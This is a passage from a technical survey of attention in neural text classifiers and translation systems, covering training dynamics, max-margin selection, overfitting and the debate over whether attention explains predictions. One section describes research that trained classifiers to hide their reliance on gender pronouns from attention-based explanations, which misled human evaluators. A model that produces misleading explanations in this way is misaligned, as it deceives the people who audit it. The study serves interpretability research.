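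For example, suppose "superb" has the embedding (2, 0), "awful" has (0, 1) and "the" has (0, 0), with λ = 1. One text contains "superb" and "the", and the other contains "awful" and "the". A query halfway between the two predictive words, (0.71, 0.71), scores "superb" 1.41 above "the" but "awful" only 0.71 above it, so the margin is 0.71. A query in the direction (0.45, 0.89) scores both words 0.89 above "the", the largest possible margin.

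Training tends towards this direction because of the factor α(1 − α) in the gradient of an attention score. Once a word has almost all of the attention in its text, this factor is roughly e^(−gap). If the halfway query grows to length 10, the gap is 14.1 for "superb" and 7.1 for "awful", so the factor is more than a thousand times as large for "awful". V then grows almost entirely along "awful" until the two gaps are about equal.

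*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this account of attention. The paper holds the output vector fixed, so polarity scores do not change, and calls a word optimal if it has the highest y·s_j in its text. Its first theorem concerns the query that minimises the loss under a limit on the query's length. As the limit rises, the query's direction approaches the max-margin direction for the optimal words, provided some query can separate them from the rest. The result holds for many decreasing loss functions because the margin effect comes from the exponential in softmax rather than from the loss.

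Gradient descent is harder to analyse because it can get stuck. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it reaches the best direction from any starting point, but only for a single training text in which all words except the best one have equal polarity scores. In general, they prove convergence only when the query starts out long enough and close enough to a max-margin direction, and that direction may select a second-best word.

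A positive review with the words "nice", "the" and "superb" shows how this can happen. The words have polarity scores of 1, 0 and 3 and attention scores of 2c, c and 0, where c is the only number that training can change. From uniform attention (c = 0), training lowers c and attention moves to "superb". But if c starts above 1.54, training raises it further. The gradient then depends mostly on "nice" and "the" because "superb" has so little weight. Attention settles on "nice", and the sentence score approaches 1 instead of 3.

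### What Wu and colleagues prove

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that training starts near the final direction, but they need strong assumptions about the data. Each training text must contain exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and every other word must be equally common under both labels. The four reviews "good film", "good plot", "bad film" and "bad plot" satisfy both conditions.

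Training has two phases. One large gradient step ties the embeddings to the labels, and the embeddings then stay fixed while the query follows gradient flow. Theorem 4.3 states that, with high probability, the length of the query grows without bound. If its direction also converges, which the theorem assumes, the final direction has two properties:

- It selects every fully predictive word.
- It has the largest margin of any direction that makes the same selection.

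The first property follows from the size of the initial step, which must be at least 4n²T² for n texts of T words. For the four reviews, this is 256. The signed frequency of "good" is 0.25, so the step raises its polarity score to about 32. Under uniform attention, every sentence score is then about 16 or −16, with the correct sign, and the loss is about one ten-millionth. Attention cannot later move entirely off "good" in even one review, because the average loss would then be at least 0.17, and gradient flow never increases the loss.

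The theorem also requires at least (88η² + 111η + 2)⁸ dimensions, where η is the step size. Even for the four reviews, that is about 10⁵⁴. This many dimensions makes the random overlaps between embeddings negligible after such a large step. Practical models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the theorem describes an idealised limit and gives no guarantee for them.

It also does not rule out ties. A query that gives "good" and "film" equal scores still selects "good", and the loss can stay low because "good" keeps half of the attention. Two lemmas narrow the possibilities. One of them, Lemma 4.4, shows that the final direction cannot select every word, so if the vocabulary has only one neutral word, attention must end up on the predictive words alone.

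Lemma 4.5 gives the same conclusion for larger vocabularies, but it requires even more dimensions and an extra condition. The condition is that the query that selects only predictive words, with gaps of at least 1, is clearly shorter than the corresponding query for any other selection. Wu and colleagues expect this to hold when all predictive words have equally strong signed frequencies. They estimate a query's length as the square root of the number of words it selects, so selecting extra neutral words should make it longer.

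The four reviews are a counterexample. If we treat the words' random starting embeddings as perpendicular vectors of length 1, the shortest suitable query that selects only "good" and "bad" has length 1. It gives those two words scores of 0.5 and gives "film" and "plot" scores of −0.5. A query that leaves "film" tied with the predictive words can be shorter, with a length of 0.87, if it gives all three a score of 0.25 and "plot" −0.75. The estimate leaves out this option because it includes the words that a query raises but not the ones that it lowers. The lemma therefore cannot rule out a tie here. Training from exactly uniform attention would still avoid one, since "film" and "plot" play identical roles and lose attention at the same rate.

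### Experiments without the assumptions

Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters until convergence on artificial texts with many predictive words. Each text was 256 words long, and the vocabulary had 2,048 words, 964 of them neutral. The other words had eight levels of predictiveness, ranging from indicating the correct label 55% of the time to 98%. Predictive words filled about 5% of the positions, or 13 per text.

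After training, polarity scores separated positive from negative words and were larger in magnitude for more predictive words. Attention scores rose with the strength of a word's association with either label. Neutral words clustered near zero on both measures. The same model with one level of attention gave similar plots for IMDB and Yelp reviews.

These plots resemble the earlier ones for the two-layer model, which first lets every word attend to every other word and then applies the usual attention layer. The two-layer model fitted the training data much better, with a final loss of about 0.00001 compared with about 0.1 for the one-layer model. The pattern appears both in a model that still makes noticeable errors and in one that fits its training texts almost perfectly.

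Wu and colleagues prepared the reviews by removing stop words, which are very common and mostly neutral words such as "the", and reducing the remaining words to their stems. This limits the comparison because the plots can't show what happens to the most common neutral words. The plots also show scores for individual words, not the gaps within each text, so they support the link between attention and predictiveness but don't show whether the query reaches a maximum margin.

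### Why the weights concentrate

Max-margin selection explains where attention goes when some words have better polarity scores than others. But attention also concentrates when all positions could do the job equally well. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a single input in which every position has its own trainable attention score and its own trainable vector. The attention scores follow the earlier rule for free scores. For a positive text and an output vector of length 1, the polarity scores grow at the rate

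ds_j/dτ = r·α_j

If all attention weights start equal and one position's polarity score is slightly higher than the rest, the feedback between attention and polarity widens that position's lead. Varre and colleagues prove that the ranking of the positions never changes, the gaps between their polarity scores keep growing, and the leading position eventually gets all the attention. The loss approaches zero, as it would with uniform attention.

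The equations can be solved almost by hand for two positions that start with polarity scores of 0.1 and 0. When the loss has fallen to 0.03, the leading position has 73% of the attention. When its share reaches 99%, the loss is about 0.000002. So most of the concentration happens long after the classifier has become accurate.

The loss function matters because attention moves only while there is an error to correct. With the logistic loss, the error shrinks so slowly that its total over time is infinite, and the weights can keep separating. With a squared loss, the model reaches its target quickly, so the total is finite and attention usually concentrates only partly. Softmax also contributes to concentration because its weights have a fixed sum, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. In simulations, Varre and colleagues replaced softmax with functions that treat each position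 separately, such as the logistic function, and did not see the same concentration.

The proof covers one input, so it doesn't account for the same word occurring in many texts. To test whether a trained model shows the same tendency, Varre and colleagues generated texts in which every word belonged to the correct class and any single word was enough to identify it. A transformer with one attention layer still concentrated on a few words. Replacing one well-chosen word could easily reverse its prediction, even though all the other words indicated the original class. The effect was weaker with more layers and more parallel attention mechanisms, which attended to different words.

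### How learning speeds change the result

If the polarity scores grow quickly, the error may disappear before attention has moved far, while slower growth gives attention more time. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) work out this trade-off for a one-layer model that predicts the next word from a mixture of class words, which identify the answer, and background words, which do not.

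Under the assumption that different words have perpendicular embeddings, and with all weights starting at zero, training reduces to two numbers. One is the attention score a of the class words relative to the background. The other is the output strength μ, which is how far a class word raises the logit of the correct answer above the others when it gets all of the attention. Dividing one of their two growth equations by the other, and adding up the changes, gives

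a + (m/n)·(exp(a) − 1) = K·(η_QK/η_OV)·μ²

where m and n are the numbers of class and background words in the text, K is a constant that depends on the data, and η_QK and η_OV are the learning rates for attention and for the output. This is the curve that Lu and colleagues found between attention scores and embedding lengths, with one new factor, the ratio of the learning rates.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy simulated the equations with five possible answers, 50 different class words for each answer, and texts of five class words and 50 background words. Solving them for the moment when the loss reaches 0.01 gives:

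| Attention learning rate relative to output | Attention on class words | Output strength, μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 54 |
| 1 | 36% | 17 |
| 100 | 96% | 6 |

Uniform attention would give the class words 9% of the total weight. All three models make almost identical predictions on these texts, so the learning rates alone determine which of the many solutions with the same loss each model reaches.

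The way a model stores its weights can have a similar effect. Many transformers store the output part as a product of two matrices, which learns faster as it grows. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the attention on class words at 20%, a model of this kind still reached a loss near zero, and raising that attention beyond 40% brought little further benefit. A model with a single output matrix learned more slowly and continued to benefit from more attention over a wider range. This fits Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that attention develops less when the classifier is more flexible.

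The main experiments changed only the learning rate for attention, on three datasets whose annotations mark the relevant words. The tasks were detecting hate speech (HateXplain), choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject, and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD). The first two used one-layer models and the third a six-layer model. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Task | Attention learning rate multiplied by | Test performance | Cases with a large share of attention on relevant words | Average attention on relevant words |
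|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 30 | 55.7% → 56.9% | 0% → 43.5% | 0.03 → 0.31 |
| Verb agreement | 100 | 92.4% → 93.4% | 41.7% → 76.9% | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| SQuAD | 20 | 56.1% → 56.9% | 12.7% → 43.0% | 0.06 → 0.10 |

Performance hardly changed, while attention to relevant words increased on every task. The size of the increase depended on the measure. On SQuAD, the share of cases with strongly focused attention more than tripled, but when traced through all six layers, average attention to relevant words rose only from 6% to 10%.

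### Weak signals and limited data

In the results so far, the classifier could find the predictive words reliably. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* studies the case where they are hard to detect. Each text is a sequence of L vectors, each with d entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. In a positive text, R of these vectors also contain a fixed signal of strength θ, at positions that vary from text to text. When d = 1,000, each noise vector has a length of about 32, so a signal of strength 5 is easy to miss.

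Averaging all positions equally dilutes the signal. If half of the texts are positive and each positive text has a signal of strength 5 at one position, even the best classifier that uses this average misclassifies 21% of texts for L = 10 and 40% for L = 100. For long sequences, the paper proves that linear classifiers need a signal strength proportional to √L, whereas attention can reach zero error with a strength that grows like log L. For L = 10,000, √L is 100 and log L is 9.2, although the theorems don't specify the constant factors. Attention can work with a weaker signal because it can pick out the position that best matches the signal, and the strongest accidental match among L noise vectors grows very slowly with L.

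These are limits for the best possible parameters. To study learning, the paper starts every parameter at zero and takes two gradient steps on one part of the data. It then fixes the query and fully trains the output vector on the rest. As noted earlier, only the output vector turns towards the signal in the first step. With κ = n/d for the number of training texts per dimension and π for the share of positive texts, the cosine of the angle between the two approaches

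x / √(1/(κL) + x²), where x = πθR/L

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. For L = 10, R = 3, θ = 6 and 20% positive texts, the cosine is 0.34 with one training text for every ten dimensions, 0.75 with one per dimension and 0.96 with ten per dimension. If sequences are ten times as long but still have three signal positions, one text per dimension gives a cosine of only 0.34.

The query picks up the signal in the second step. As κ grows, the absolute value of its cosine with the signal approaches 1, with a gap proportional to 1/κ. But the cosine can be negative, in which case the query directs attention away from the signal. More attention to positions that resemble the output vector raises the sentence score, which reduces the error on positive texts but increases it on negative ones. When positive texts are rare, the negative ones can dominate the gradient. With ten positions,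 one of which carries the signal, 20% positive texts and very small first steps, the gradient formula implies that the signal strength must exceed about 5.5 for the query to point toward the signal. A larger first step for the constant term in the output avoids the problem, because the constant then already reflects that most texts are negative, and the classifier makes smaller errors on them.

The paper also derives the exact test error after the final training stage, in the limit where d and n grow together. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions, ten positions and a signal of strength 5 closely matched the formula, and attention had a lower test error than both the linear classifier that averages the positions and the one that gives each position its own weights. But if too little data or poor step sizes leave the query only weakly aligned with the signal, attention can do worse than a linear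 classifier, even with unlimited data for the final stage.

### Fitting wrong labels

Real training sets contain labelling mistakes. When a favourable review is labelled "negative", the gradient rule lowers the attention score of "superb" because the word is evidence against that label. Attention moves to words that happen to fit the label, such as a name that occurs in no other review. A classifier can memorise the mistake in this way, which may or may not damage its predictions on new texts.

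Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* that a model can fit wrong training labels and still classify new texts accurately. Each of their texts has one signal vector, which depends on the true label, and at least one random noise vector. They flip a small share of the training labels at random. Under the right conditions, the model fits every training label after two gradient steps, including the flipped ones, and its error on new texts with correct labels is close to zero.

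In the first step, the output vector learns the signal, so the model classifies the correctly labelled texts well and gets those with flipped labels wrong. The mislabelled texts therefore have the largest errors and dominate the second step. Attention in these texts moves to the noise vectors, and the output vector learns to associate each noise vector with its text's flipped label. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the memorised noise has little effect on how the model classifies a new text.

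The theorem requires at least on the order of n² log n dimensions, few flipped labels and a step size within a range only 2% wide. The signal must have length c·√(d/n), where c is at least 6 for texts of two vectors. For c = 6, the theorem guarantees that texts with flipped labels give at least 97% of their attention to noise, but it guarantees only that correctly labelled texts give at least 2% to the signal. If c stays constant, a sharper version raises this second minimum to 50%, which is no more than uniform attention would give.

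One simulation used 200 training texts of two vectors each, in 40,000 dimensions, with 5% of the labels flipped. Attention shifted towards the signal in correctly labelled texts and towards the noise in those with flipped labels, and the model fitted all labels after two steps. With a smaller step size, this took about 150 steps. The signal length of 30 corresponds to c = 2.1, so the behaviour also occurs outside the theorem's conditions.

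When the signal is weak, a classifier can fit every training label and still misclassify new texts. Magen and colleagues prove this for the solution with the largest margin on the labels, when the lengths of the query and the output vector are limited and each text has two vectors. If the signal is shorter than a small constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of training texts, this solution misclassifies at least one in 16 new texts with correct labels. The proof does not cover gradient descent, but simulations with 900 dimensions and five vectors per text showed a similar boundary. Models that had fitted all their training labels did well on new texts only if the squared ratio of signal length to noise length was above roughly 2.1/n. With 200 training texts, the signal has to be more than about a tenth as long as a noise vector.

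## Why a classifier can be accurate while attending to unhelpful words

Attention can also end up on uninformative words even when every training label is correct and the signal is easy to find. This can happen because many combinations of attention weights and polarity scores give the same loss, so a large polarity score for a word can make up for a small weight on it. An encoder can also copy information about a word to other positions, and the classifier can then attend to those positions instead.

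### Training a classifier to look away

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced both effects on purpose. They labelled Wikipedia biographies as female or male solely by the pronouns in them, so a classifier that uses the pronouns can be right every time. Without the pronouns, their best model reached 73%. They then added a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times

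−log(1 − total attention weight on the pronouns)

One of Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers had no encoder. The penalty cut its attention to the pronouns from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. When the researchers set the small remaining weights to zero, accuracy dropped to about 50%, so the classifier still relied on them. The pronouns' embeddings had grown much longer during training, which made up for the lost attention. This is the same trade between weight and polarity as in the "drags" example.

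Another classifier, which had an LSTM encoder, was still 100% accurate when trained with the penalty, though it gave the pronouns less than a millionth of a percent of its attention. Setting their weights to zero left accuracy above 99%, and their embeddings had not grown. The LSTM had already carried the information to other positions.

Reducing attention to useful words sometimes lowered accuracy. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each SST review and penalised attention to the whole review. The LSTM classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 61%, but BERT, a much larger pretrained transformer, stayed at about 91%.

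They also tested whether such weights mislead people. Three graduate students looked at predictions of whether a biography described a physician or a surgeon, with the most attended words highlighted. Gender helped the classifiers with this task. With normal attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalised classifier, which also relied on gender, they judged that gender had influenced none of them.

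### How an LSTM spreads a keyword

Information can spread without any penalty. Snell and colleagues generated sequences of 40 tokens, each drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 40. A sequence was positive if it contained the number 1, which appeared only once in each positive sequence. They trained an LSTM classifier with uniform attention and tracked the log-odds of the lexical probe at several positions.

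Early in training, the probe was highest at the keyword, lower at the next position, and much lower at the end of the sequence. After long training, it was highest at the last position and second highest just after the keyword, and it had fallen to about the average at the keyword itself.

An LSTM can do this because of its memory. In simplified form, the memory m at position t is

m_t = f_t·m_(t−1) + i_t·g_t

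where g_t is new content from the current word, and the gates f_t and i_t are learned numbers between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. With small random starting values, f_t is about 0.5, so only 3% of a word's contribution remains after five steps. If training raises f_t to 0.99, 74% remains after 30 steps.

When attention is uniform, training favours longer memory. Suppose a text has 40 positions and the keyword is at position 10. If only that position has a polarity score of 4 and the rest have 0, the sentence score is 4/40 = 0.1. If the memory preserves the signal to the end, positions 10 to 40 all have a score of 4, and the sentence score is (31 × 4)/40 = 3.1. The last position also has an advantage over earlier ones, because a memory that runs forwards has always passed the keyword by then. In a bidirectional LSTM, the first position should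 benefit in the same way from the backward pass, but Snell and colleagues did not report the probe result for that position.

The assumption that a word's information stays at that word's position is reasonable at the start of training but wrong later. Selective attention should reduce the spread of information to other positions, since the gradient for a hidden state is proportional to its attention weight. Once the keyword has most of the attention, copying its information to other positions helps little.

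On real texts, normally trained classifiers spread information widely across positions. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured the average lexical probe over all positions in correctly classified texts. If only a few words in a text were predictive and the rest were neutral, this average would be close to 0.5. For LSTM classifiers it was 0.63 on IMDB, 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on AG News. In a typical news article, nearly any single position would have been enough to predict the topic.

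Snell and colleagues defend the false assumption by citing a correct prediction. One of them expected a simple copying task to be easy, but their theory predicted that training could fail, and it sometimes did. This is a fair reason to use the assumption as a guide to early training, but not to treat each hidden state in a fully trained classifier as a stand-in for its own word.

### Changing the weights after training

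The dispute over whether attention explains a classifier's predictions began with studies of trained classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained LSTM classifiers on SST, IMDB, AG News, 20 Newsgroups, tweets about drug side effects and two sets of hospital discharge notes. They then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed.

"Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. It also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by at most one percentage point. In one negative film review, the classifier attended strongly to "waste" and gave the positive label a probability of 1%. Weights that favoured "was" gave practically the same probability, and shuffling the weights changed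 it by a median of only 0.6 percentage points. Across the datasets, the search often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals.

The formula for the sentence score makes this less surprising. With the hidden states fixed, the weights only have to sum to one and produce roughly the same average polarity, so the weights for a 179-word review can still change in 177 directions. The sentence score can also vary widely when the classifier is confident. A prediction of 1% is allowed to move anywhere between 0% and 2%, so any sentence score below −3.9 is acceptable.

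In some texts, attention can shift much less without changing the prediction. If "drags" is the only word with a nonzero polarity score, moving attention away from it must change the sentence score. Jain and Wallace found something similar in discharge notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence of the diagnosis. Changing the attention weights on those notes often changed the prediction considerably.

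Jain and Wallace also compared attention with saliency. On IMDB, the average Kendall correlation between the two was 0.37 for the LSTM classifier and about 0.65 for one that processed each word separately. On 20 Newsgroups, it was about 0.1 for the LSTM and again about 0.65 for the other classifier. Jain and Wallace suspect the LSTM's correlations are lower because it mixes information from different words. That is plausible, but part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because saliency depends directly on the attention weight when each word is processed separately.

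Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker requirement, that attention weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the prediction, regardless of which words those states represent. They used topic labels from Yahoo Answers and ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten classes. In each test, they set some weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one.

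In the two-label model, removing position j in this way changes the sentence score by

α_j(S − s_j) / (1 − α_j)

A position can have a large attention weight without being important. If its polarity score equals the sentence score, removing the position doesn't change that sentence score. This is true of every position if the encoder has spread the evidence evenly.

Serrano and Smith's results are consistent with this. In their hierarchical classifiers, removing the most attended sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. They also removed positions one at a time until the class changed. Ranking positions by the gradient for their attention weights usually required fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. In the two-label model, this gradient is the polarity score. In every model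 with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

The type of encoder made a large difference. Models that applied an LSTM-like encoder to the whole text often kept their prediction until most of the attention was removed. Models whose encoder combined only neighbouring words changed their prediction sooner, and models with no encoder changed it sooner still. Without an encoder, attention ranked positions about as well as gradients did, or better. But these models were less accurate, by 3 to 6 percentage points when they used a single attention layer.

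### Training the whole classifier to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no attention layer had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text, but an attention layer must compute the weights for all texts from one set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second LSTM classifier to match a normal one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the normal one's.

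They also tested whether the attended words were useful in themselves by training a small network that processes each word separately and averages the results with weights taken from another model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts that the classifier finds.

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
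| LSTM, normal attention | 77.5% | 93.8% | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| LSTM, trained with uniform attention | 70.6% | 89.9% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| LSTM, trained to attend elsewhere | 69.0% | 93.8% | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| Word-by-word network, uniform weights | 40.4% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 86.3% |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 69.9% | 92.0% | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| Word-by-word network, normal LSTM's weights | 75.3% | 93.1% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
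| Word-by-word network, weights of the LSTM that attends elsewhere | 50.3% | 93.2% | 59.2% | 70.0% |

On IMDB, the LSTM that attended elsewhere did as well as the normal one, although their weights differed greatly. But the word-by-word network did worse with the first LSTM's weights than with uniform ones. That LSTM's hidden states at the positions it attended to must have held useful information that the words themselves did not provide. The normal LSTM's weights helped the word-by-word network on all four datasets, so normal training had put weight on words that are predictive without their context.

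Such alternative solutions may be harder to find for other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

How well a classifier tolerates uninformative attention also depends on whether it can adapt to it during training. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, training with uniform attention lowered F1 by only 2.3 points on IMDB and 0.8 on 20 Newsgroups. When Tutek and Šnajder imposed uniform weights on an already trained classifier, F1 fell by 10 to 19 points on IMDB and 10 to 35 on 20 Newsgroups, depending on the type of attention. A task may therefore not require selective attention, even though a particular trained classifier relies on it.

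### Two questions about attention

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that very different weights can support the same predictions, and they advise against treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several valid explanations, that an attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that saliency is not a gold standard.

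Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace think a highlighted word should be responsible for the prediction, and that a different highlight should mean a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations exist. They also distinguish faithful explanations, which describe how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which make sense to a reader. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but Pruthi and colleagues' experiment shows that a plausible highlight can leave out a word the prediction depends on.

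The two-stage account describes where standard training leads attention, and it can be right even if other weights would work equally well. Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers attended mostly to the pronouns unless a penalty was added to move attention away from them. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction on an artificial sequence task. Several attention patterns fit the data, including some that spread attention over many positions, but training consistently found the one with concentrated, non-overlapping attention.

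The two-stage account describes a general tendency for attention to favour predictive words after training, but the weights may not explain the prediction for a single text. A word with a large weight may have a polarity score near zero, and a hidden state with a large weight may contain information from elsewhere in the text.

Recent papers still disagree about how well attention explains a prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, defends attention to sentences as a partial explanation and tests this by removing the sentences that receive the most attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that raw attention weights are not enough to show what caused a prediction, and favours experiments that disable parts of the model.

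Other researchers combine attention with other information. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes a method that multiplies each weight by its gradient, because the weight alone does not show whether attention affected the output. In the simple two-label model, this product is α_j·s_j, the position's contribution to the sentence score. *Contribution Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using the size and direction of the vectors as well as the attention weights. Its measure predicted word importance better than raw attention in every model and dataset tested.

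The saliency measures that attention is compared with are disputed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of changing a whole word, and that deleting words creates inputs unlike those seen in training. A low correlation between attention and saliency therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

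### Keeping attention tied to words

If the encoder is the problem, one remedy is to make each hidden state retain its own word. Tutek and Šnajder point out that classification gives an LSTM no reason to do so. They tried several additions to training, including a task in which the model has to predict hidden words from their context. A simpler method, called tying, adds a penalty proportional to the average squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding:

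(1/L) Σ_j ‖h_j − e_j‖²

To see how much the classifiers relied on their attention, they shuffled the weights after training. These are averages over five runs with additive attention:

| Dataset | F1, normal | F1, tied | Drop after shuffling, normal | Drop after shuffling, tied | Average probe, normal | Average probe, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2% | 83.5% | 5.0 | 18.0 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
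| AG News | 95.9% | 95.0% | 3.9 | 14.6 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9% | 91.4% | 14.1 | 43.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 87.1% | 13.4 | 43.3 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Anemia | 92.4% | 91.3% | 22.4 | 27.6 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most about one point and made the classifiers much more dependent on where they attended. The lower average probe score suggests that fewer positions could decide the label alone. This supports the idea that spreading caused much of the earlier insensitivity to changed weights. It doesn't prove that the attended words are the right ones. Tutek and Šnajder recommend testing that on texts in which people have marked the relevant words.

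Adding layers weakened the link again. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling the attention weights of the normal IMDB classifier lowered F1 by only 1.4 points, and the drop for the tied classifier shrank from 43 points to 21. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary.

They also found that attention could fail to develop. When the query in their dot-product version started with small values, attention always became uniform, and changing the weights had no effect on F1. Larger starting values solved the problem. The differences between attention scores were probably too small to matter, as with the large scaling factors in Sun and Lu's experiments.

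An attention layer receives the whole text before choosing its weights, so the weights can also reveal the label. For example, the layer could attend to one meaningless token in positive texts and another in negative ones. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) calls such solutions combinatorial shortcuts. One of its remedies first trains the rest of the model with random attention, so that the weights initially contain no information about the label. Another reweights the training examples. Both greatly reduced attention to meaningless tokens.

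Attention can also favour the wrong sentiment words. *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (Feng, Lin and Ma, 2023) describes a negative sentence that uses "better" and "free" ironically. Both words usually occur in positive texts, and the classifier attends to them instead of to "leave", the word that shows the writer's opinion. Early training makes this mistake more likely because common predictive words gain polarity faster than rare ones.

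Their method first trains a classifier normally and then freezes it. For each text, it adds as much random noise as possible to the word embeddings while keeping the prediction and the final hidden state nearly unchanged. A word that tolerates little noise counts as important. If σ_j is the amount of noise that word j tolerates, its target attention weight is proportional to

exp(1 − σ_j / largest σ in the text)

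The classifier then trains again with a penalty for departing from these targets. Average accuracy across seven datasets rose from 82.2% to 83.7% for an LSTM classifier with attention. Pretrained transformers gained less, between about 0.5 and 0.8 points. Feng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already reduced the bias.

The method may help partly by spreading attention more evenly. The exponent lies between 0 and 1, so no word's target can be more than 2.7 times another's. In a 19-word sentence, a word's target can be at most 13%, compared with an equal share of 5%. The published examples show attention moving to useful rare words such as "drowsy", but the gain in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifier improved because it attended to better words or because its attention was less concentrated.

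## What carries over to translation systems

Translation systems need selective attention much more than classifiers, which can often do without it. Each word a translation system writes usually depends on a different word of the source sentence, so the system's attention has to move at every step. Snell and colleagues developed their two-stage account for such systems and treated classification as a special case.

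### From one output word to many

A classifier is a translation system that writes one word, "positive" or "negative", and then stops. Snell and colleagues' translation system encodes the source sentence with a bidirectional LSTM, as their classifier does, and adds a decoder. The decoder is another LSTM, which reads the translation as it grows. Its state d_t summarises the words written before step t. The attention formulas gain an index for the step:

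a_tj = d_t·Qh_j

α_tj = exp(a_tj) / Σ_k exp(a_tk)

c_t = Σ_j α_tj h_j

Q is a learned matrix. A small network combines the average c_t with d_t and assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The loss is the sum of −log(probability of the correct word) over the whole translation. If there is only one step and two possible words, this is the same as the classifier's loss.

The classifier uses the same query V for every text, but the translation system computes a new query from d_t at each step. "Dog" should have a high attention score when the system is about to write "Hund" and a low one at the next step. So, unlike in Sun and Lu's classifier, an attention score doesn't measure how important a word is across the whole dataset.

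The decoder state also affects the output directly. After "New", a system can often predict "York" without using the source sentence. When the decoder alone predicts the next word well, little error remains, so attention gets only a weak gradient.

The vocabulary is much larger too. Snell and colleagues split their texts into pieces, which are words or word fragments from a list of 8,000 that both languages share. Each source word needs 8,000 logits instead of the one polarity score it needs in a classifier. An untrained system gives the correct next piece a probability of about 1/8,000, for a loss of 9.0, compared with 0.69 for an untrained two-label classifier. In translation, the lexical probe measures the probability of the correct next piece, with the decoder state unchanged.

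The bag-of-words proxy from the earlier analysis also extends to translation if it ignores the decoder state. Its prediction is then the same at every step, so it uses the bag of source words to predict the bag of target words. Each target word acts as a separate training example, and the derivation of the first gradient works as before. The co-occurrence table now covers every combination of a source word i and a target word o:

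C_io = Σ_m (occurrences of i in source m) × (occurrences of o in target m) / L_m

### The same table in a model from 1993

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, built this table for a different purpose. They worked at IBM with the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in English and French, and wanted to find which words correspond without marking them by hand. Their simplest method, Model 1, treats each French word as if it were produced by picking a word e from the English sentence at random, with equal chances for all of them, and then picking a French translation f with probability t(f|e). Every English sentence also includes an invisible "empty" word, which accounts for French words that have no English counterpart.

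For an English sentence of l words, the probability of a French sentence is proportional to

Π_j [ 1/(l+1) · Σ_i t(f_j|e_i) ]

where j runs over the French words and i over the English ones. The order of the words makes no difference. Brown and colleagues estimate the translation probabilities with the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm:

1. Start with all translation probabilities equal.
2. In each sentence pair, divide every French word among the English words in proportion to t(f|e).
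3. Add up these fractions over all sentence pairs, and divide each English word's entries by their total to get new probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

In the first round all probabilities are equal, so each English word gets a share of 1/(l+1) of every French word. Snell and colleagues leave out the empty word, which makes the share 1/L and the first table of fractions exactly C. Leaving out the empty word changes little in long sentences, where, for example, a share of 1/31 becomes 1/30.

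Suppose a corpus has only two sentence pairs, "kalter Tee" with "cold tea" and "kalter Saft" with "cold juice". The first table is

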